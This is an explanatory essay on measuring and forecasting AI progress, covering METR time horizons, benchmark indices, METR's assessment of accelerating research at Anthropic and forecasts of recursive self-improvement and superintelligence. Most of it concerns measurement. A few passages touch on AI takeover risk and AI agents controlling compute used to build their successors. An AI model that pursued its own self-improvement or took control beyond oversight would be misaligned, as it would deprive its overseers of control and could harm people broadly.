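Nobody knows which column best matches how much more capable the models have become, but counting in hours gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 5.3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has one of about 12 hours. In hours, that single step would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI. METR instead reports doubling times, so equal multiples count as equal steps. On that scale, exponential growth in the horizon is a steady pace, and progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

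The last rows of the benchmark column show saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Researchers then write a harder test. The newsletter Understanding AI cites Humanity's Last Exam, which followed an older test, MMLU, in early 2025. The best score on the new exam was 13.4% at its release and later rose to 44.7%, achieved by Google's Gemini 3.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. These gains can't be converted directly into MMLU points, and they must shrink as scores approach 100%.

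The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines old and new tests by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A model of capability *C* gets the following share of a benchmark right:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The scores in the benchmark column above follow this curve, with a(C − D) rising by 1.5 at each release, so the ECI would space the five models equally.

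Those distances depend on the assumed curve. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but widen the gaps between the recent ones. Researchers also tend to write benchmarks that separate the models available at the time, so a bend in the index may come from the tests as well as the models.

### The time horizon since 2019

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon at METR, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks:

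| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on the set. Switching to the revised tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper. METR thinks the revised tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

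Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. It found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

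This may explain some of the fast growth after 2024. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That is a doubling roughly every two and a half months, mostly within Fithian's easy range. Over the next nine months the horizon rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every three and a half to four months. So growth slowed somewhat beyond the easy range but was still much faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months.

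Errors in the human times can shift the horizons a lot without changing the trend much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate more. For example, if METR's fastest people did the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

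### Why long tasks are hard to measure

By early 2026, the newest models could do nearly everything in METR's task set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which would take 11 to 16 months at METR's recent doubling times of 89 to 131 days. With estimates this uncertain, the time horizon can't show whether progress sped up over half a year.

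Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they take a lot of work to prepare. Timing three people on a 200-hour task requires 600 hours of skilled work and yields one data point. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

METR returned to the problem in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities AI research needs are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

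In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that still depend on human judgement. Progress on them is hard to plot as a trend, because an expert has to judge each answer and usefulness has no natural unit. If every design fails, the result also doesn't show how close the models are to producing a useful one.

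### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by studying a company from the inside. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

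Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) consider the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves.

Outside readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had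 several plausible interpretations.

The published case centres on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The index is logarithmic, so if 12 points a year corresponds to sixfold annual growth in effective compute, as on the ECI, then 1.9 times as many points corresponds to about 30-fold growth.

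The estimate is uncertain in several ways:

| Basis | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval excludes a constant pace, but it applies only to METR's main method. The other methods give results as low as 1.1, which would leave little acceleration to explain. The estimate can also depend heavily on the date chosen as the start of the faster period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, reports a speedup of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the starting date.

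METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend could better reflect real capability. A third possibility is that some companies sped up and others did not, in which case we would expect a combined figure between 1 and 1.9.

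The 1.9 figure also can't show whether the pace is still rising, because it compares average growth in two periods. A single jump to 1.9 times the old pace in October 2025 would give about the same result as a steady rise from 1 to 2.8 times over the following year, but only the steady rise would suggest continuing acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary that summarises METR's other findings, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

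METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. METR did have data on compute and staff, the most obvious alternative causes, so its guess is better informed than an outsider's, though readers have to take much of it on trust.

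If AI supplies 80% of the extra pace, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures the same way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Under Redwood Research's formula from earlier in the year, researchers would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to produce that effect with compute fixed. This is close to the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported and far above Redwood Research's own guess of 1.55. Either AI was helping researchers much more by October than Redwood Research had thought in the spring, or the formula understates how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster, or METR's figure is too high.

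### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind found that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Both facts about code can be true, because a person can direct a change without writing any of it. AI also writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a high share of AI-written code evidently does not determine whether a company's progress speeds up. The 88% figure is more informative, because it means only about one change in eight went through without human direction or help. It does not measure how much time people spent on the changes they did direct or help with.

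Even with a steady slope, AI may have supplied part of the growing research effort that a constant pace requires, alongside more staff and compute. The index shows only that the combined effect of these inputs did not exceed the effect of rising difficulty by enough to make the slope steeper.

One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment. It is hard to tell from a single high score whether progress has accelerated lastingly or the model benefited from a one-time increase in compute. Later models would distinguish the two, because their scores would keep rising faster than the old rate only if the acceleration lasted.

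Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the company's AI work, sounded more confident about AI's role in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models.

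Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not necessarily contradict the October report, because a feedback loop can contribute to every new model while the overall pace stays constant. Releases can also become more frequent without progress speeding up. If a company releases models twice as often and each improves half as much, capability rises at the same rate as before. The company may have seen new evidence in the weeks between the report and the interview, but a measured index is stronger evidence of the pace than a general remark.

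### Reinforcement learning and larger training runs

Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, well before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. AI can't have caused much of the 2024 speedup, because Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025. So AI progress can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with the feedback loop.

A likely reason is reinforcement learning, which companies began to use on a large scale to train models in coding and mathematics. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies can raise reinforcement learning's share of training compute only so far. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold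 and still have 90% left for everything else. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double the amount without buying more chips.

METR's result suggests that Anthropic had not experienced this slowdown by October 2026. The earlier period in METR's comparison, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes most of the fast growth in time horizons, so the 1.9-fold speedup is in addition to that growth. Reinforcement learning could still explain part of the second speedup, for example if Anthropic increased its use later than other companies or found better ways to use it.

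Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks. This is partly why METR limits its twofold estimate to well-specified tasks. The models' poor results at designing tests suggest that their judgement has improved less, so an index based on checkable tasks may overstate how quickly AI is becoming able to run research by itself.

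Larger training runs are another possible cause. A tenfold increase in compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points, almost as much as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. One unusually large run could therefore look like more than a year of ordinary progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked information described that model as part of a new tier of larger models. If its compute was above Anthropic's usual trend, later models might return to a slower pace.

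There is little evidence for this. The same analysis includes a speculative estimate that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest training runs would predict. Mythos Preview could still have used much more compute than Anthropic's earlier models. But METR could examine Anthropic's compute data directly and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is evidence against compute as the main cause.

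### Unreleased models and tuned scores

People who see only public models may notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz says the public data fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but that this explanation fails when Anthropic's internal models are included. Recent additions to the data, including internal models, raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

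The delay before release can distort the trend too. If every model were released three months after completion, the trend in public releases would lag by three months but be equally steep. If the delay grew from three months to six over a year, twelve months of models would be released over fifteen months, and progress would look 20% slower than it was. Comparisons between companies therefore need to use the same type of date, completion or release, for all of them.

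Training models for the skills a test measures can instead exaggerate the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important range of task lengths in METR's set contained only 14 tasks, mostly in computer security and machine learning. Companies already train their models for these skills for commercial reasons, and success on one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. The score could therefore rise much faster than the models' ability at other work of the same length.

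The AECI might have a similar weakness. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its own index above Epoch AI's independent one. METR considers the possibility that Anthropic's models are *less* tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Tests that Anthropic had never seen could help settle the question, especially if researchers ran them on models from before and after October 2025.

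Google DeepMind's index and the AECI may also use different benchmarks and space their scores differently. One company's progress would look slower if its index used a nearly saturated test, and the other's might look faster if its index used a newer one. Scoring both companies' internal models on the same index would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Until someone does that, there is stronger evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic than for one across the whole field, and the size of Anthropic's acceleration is less certain than its existence.

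### Discoveries and revenue

Measures outside the benchmarks avoid some of these problems. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up such discoveries. An AI company can't improve these records by training its model on the test, and the discoveries have value outside the laboratory. If language models sped up the discovery of algorithms useful for building AI, they would also contribute directly to the feedback loop.

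However, counts of discoveries need careful interpretation. If AI makes it easier to search old software for security flaws, the number found may jump and then fall once the most obvious ones are gone, even if the models keep improving. A count also gives minor and major results the same weight. A sudden rise in solved mathematical problems could reflect people and AI systems choosing to work on those problems more, as well as greater ability. Records that end in August also exclude any effect of later models.

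Revenue is another measure of progress, since it depends on what customers will pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could have risen without any company growing faster than before, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

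Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

The same thing can happen with capability. A chart of the best available model at each date gets steeper when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, even if both keep their old pace. METR's figure for Anthropic avoids this problem because it compares the company with its own past.

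## Forecasts of how fast self-improving AI could advance

A forecast about self-improving AI has to cover three things: when AI systems will do all the research at an AI company, how much faster progress will then be, and how far it will go before it slows down. People often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ widely. For example, full automation might come in 2027 and only double the pace of progress, or it might come in 2035 and produce ten years of progress in one year.

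Forecasters also use different milestones. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have three:

- An *automated coder* is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that the company would choose, on its own, over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

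The first two need only narrow capability. The third needs broad capability and is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

### The first year after full automation

Forethought's 2025 simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on, the company's compute stays constant and nobody pauses the work to check its safety. The simulation does not predict when a company will reach this starting point.

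The simulation runs many times with different random values for three main quantities. The first is the immediate jump in the speed of software progress, which ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold. The second is the returns to research, *r*, which determine whether the pace then rises or falls. The third is the distance to the limits of software, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so achieving three years of AI progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

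The simulation gives a chance of about 60% that AI makes more than three years of progress in under one year, and about 20% that it makes more than ten. The assumed initial jump in pace can account for most of this result. The simulation draws the jump from a range of twofold to 32-fold, treating equal ratios as equally likely, so the chance that it is at least sixfold is ln(32/6)/ln(32/2), or 60%. The right-hand column below repeats this calculation for the other results, assuming the pace stays constant after the first day.

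| Progress and time taken | Simulation | Initial jump only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year or less | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year or less | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months or less | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months or less | about 10% | 0% |

Over a year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because the simulation runs that speed up roughly offset the ones that slow down. It matters much more over four months, because ten years of progress in that time would require software to advance 60 times as fast, more than the largest jump the simulation allows.

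The evidence for the jump is weak. Davidson and Houlden relied partly on guesses by five AI researchers, whose average estimate of the overall speed-up rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 14 when they considered its sources one by one. The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so a shortage of chips never puts a hard limit on research.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm. In 2014, Nick Bostrom considered a transition to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible. In 2025, by contrast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that an intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

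### METR's 2025 pilot survey

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records on general forecasting questions. Respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

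The two years had to begin by the start of 2027, so a threefold pace that began in 2028 would not count. A low answer could therefore reflect doubts about the date, the speed-up or both.

Follow-up questions partly separated these doubts. Assuming AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Assuming a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts apparently doubted mainly that automation would come in time, whereas some superforecasters also doubted that it would cause such a large acceleration.

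The survey had 18 participants, so a few different answers could shift these medians, and METR calls the results only suggestive. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this does not settle the question either. The finding covers one company and falls short of a threefold increase. However, METR measured it against 2024 and 2025, when progress was probably already faster than in the survey's base period, so the increase over that base period was probably more than twofold.

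### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of an intelligence explosion in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

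The authors considered that year the most likely, but their medians were later because they spread the remaining probability over many later years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that, by February 2026, AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario on quantitative measures. At that rate, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Data up to July raised the figure to about 75%, which would move the end of takeoff to around December 2028.

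Over the same months, the forecasters moved their own dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

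By August the team preferred a different method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It extrapolates the factor by which AI speeds up coding. It measures growth in that factor minus one, so going from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. The forecast timelines became only slightly shorter.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed them sharply. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model used by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, which is how they read METR's figures. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They reached the first date in several ways:

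| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

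The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company and partly on what its staff say about themselves. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out any speedup from further automation, so their dates could be too late.

The February date needs the most caution because it comes from the rare simulated histories that resemble METR's findings. If the model's forecast was off because its structure is wrong, the histories that happen to match today's pace may still be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

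They also calculate that the 1.7-fold speed-up puts real progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most other measures lag behind it. The lead depends on METR's central estimate and would probably disappear at the low end of its range.

### Extrapolating from a doubled pace

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from a doubled pace to the uplift that researchers must be getting:

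1. Training compute contributes to progress too, and AI hasn't sped up its growth. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for error in METR's estimate.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up of labour must be the square of that, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more uplift. After several months, the figure might be about 10.

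Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain. It is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. Redwood Research's formula, which has no term for rising difficulty, gives about 5.3 for the same doubling.

Better models should speed researchers up further, which should help them produce better models sooner. Cotra finds that if this effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it extends a short trend and assumes that each gain will keep leading to another.

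The result depends heavily on that assumption. Starting from twice the old pace, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years if the pace stayed constant, 2.2 years if it doubled every year, and 1.5 years if it doubled every six months. METR compared only two average rates, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

In May, before the METR report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He also gave a 30% chance by 2027 and relied mainly on benchmark trends, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further",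 but his probability concerns only the date of automation. By October, he considered it evident that the early stages of the singularity had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), a claim that is harder to check than a dated probability.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has estimated the chance of superintelligence, a later milestone than full automation of AI research. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put it at about one in three within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Superintelligence would be able to do AI research, so his estimate implies at least a one in three chance of full automation in the same year. He is therefore more confident of early automation than Clark was in May.

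### Early automation without an explosion

Cotra's extrapolation moves from the present speed-up to full automation and then to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these steps separately. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because models are already better at it than he had realised and are improving faster, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards on fixed compute. Continued acceleration depends on three links in the loop, and the findings have different implications for each.

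A moderate rise in AI capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, recently produced a large rise in useful research work. Davidson now thinks the link between capability and research labour is much stronger than he used to.

*From labour to total research effort.* Progress roughly doubled with no matching acceleration in compute, which rules out the view that a chip shortage would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Chips could still become the limit later. For example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between labour and compute fits Cotra's figures well, but it implies that the next tenfold increase in labour would only about double research, and that later increases would add less and less. Davidson also notes that some algorithms may work well only in ever larger training runs.

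*From research effort to capability.* Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier. Davidson therefore thinks each unit of research effort yields slightly more capability than he had assumed. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise this estimate further, because something else must explain the faster progress.

Davidson concludes that progress may or may not accelerate after full automation, and he is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project is. Without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. His 2025 simulation implied a bigger jump, with a median eightfold speed-up in software, equivalent to about four times the recent overall pace.

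### Reasons to expect a slower course

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who led one of the main attempts to estimate *r*, gives a 10–20% chance of an explosion driven by software alone in the next three years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he argues that such an explosion would require improvement over many powers of ten while the stock of chips stays fixed and the stock of real data stays roughly fixed. He thinks there is too little evidence that this can happen. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, puts the chance above 50%.

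Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but by 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, although he considers full automation of AI research in 2027 only slightly more likely than not. If AI research isn't fully automated by the end of 2027, that will be mild evidence against his view.

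In *Where I stand on RSI*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts "lossy self-improvement". He argues that AI can automate too narrow a part of research to offset the exponentially rising cost of better models, that running more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and that AI can do little about resource shortages or company politics. He expects AI to soon make designing and testing experiments ten times as fast, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. On this view, AI helps companies maintain their pace as costs rise. Lambert wrote in September, before the METR report, and a doubled pace at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only maintains the pace. He had said that foundational, imaginative breakthroughs by AI would change his mind.

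Lambert quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who predicts no superintelligence before about 2034. But Ngo expects progress so fast that people who argued for short timelines will seem to have been right.

Lambert also published a summary of forecasts that three AI researchers gave on Patel's podcast. John Schulman expected a tenfold productivity uplift for AI researchers in about two years, and Charlie O'Neill in five to ten. Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years, and O'Neill in five to ten. Within months, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift. Either the tenfold uplift came years earlier than O'Neill expected, or the staff mean something weaker by uplift than he did.

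A different objection concerns what AI can learn from automatic scoring. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although earlier in the year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) bases this forecast partly on AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a critic, Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game, and that this takes suitable data and practice environments.

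Patel answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. Methods developed on narrow tasks also tend to spread, as the Transformer did from translation to other kinds of text and to images. This is a good answer for research on learning algorithms, but a weaker one for work such as designing new tests, where METR's researchers judged none of the models' attempts useful.

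Some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously still think the latest forecasts are too aggressive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some readers of the METR report now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028.

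### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen.

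| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
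| Solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks in the table. He rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

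Specialists also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt had written in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the trend.

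Other records mostly contain the opposite error, predicting progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by August only one of the five it had settled had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce that year. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human work within twenty years and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Neither site gives a representative error rate, because the first selects prominent predictions and the second selects failed ones.

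The two kinds of record are consistent if people underestimate progress on defined tasks and overestimate how soon AI will replace people altogether. Forecasting when AI will become a superhuman researcher involves both kinds of prediction. Much of the work consists of tasks that computers can check, where forecasts have underestimated progress. But the AI would also have to do everything else that human researchers do, and the dates predicted for complete replacement have usually been too early.

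Many of Todd's misses also share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. If a forecast already uses the faster trend, shortening it again because older forecasts were too slow would be double counting.

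Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two is also a poor guide to who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The forecasting record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that progress will return to its slower pre-2024 trend, and to take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after automation, because none of the forecasts that Todd scored tested whether progress can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

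## What work remains for human researchers

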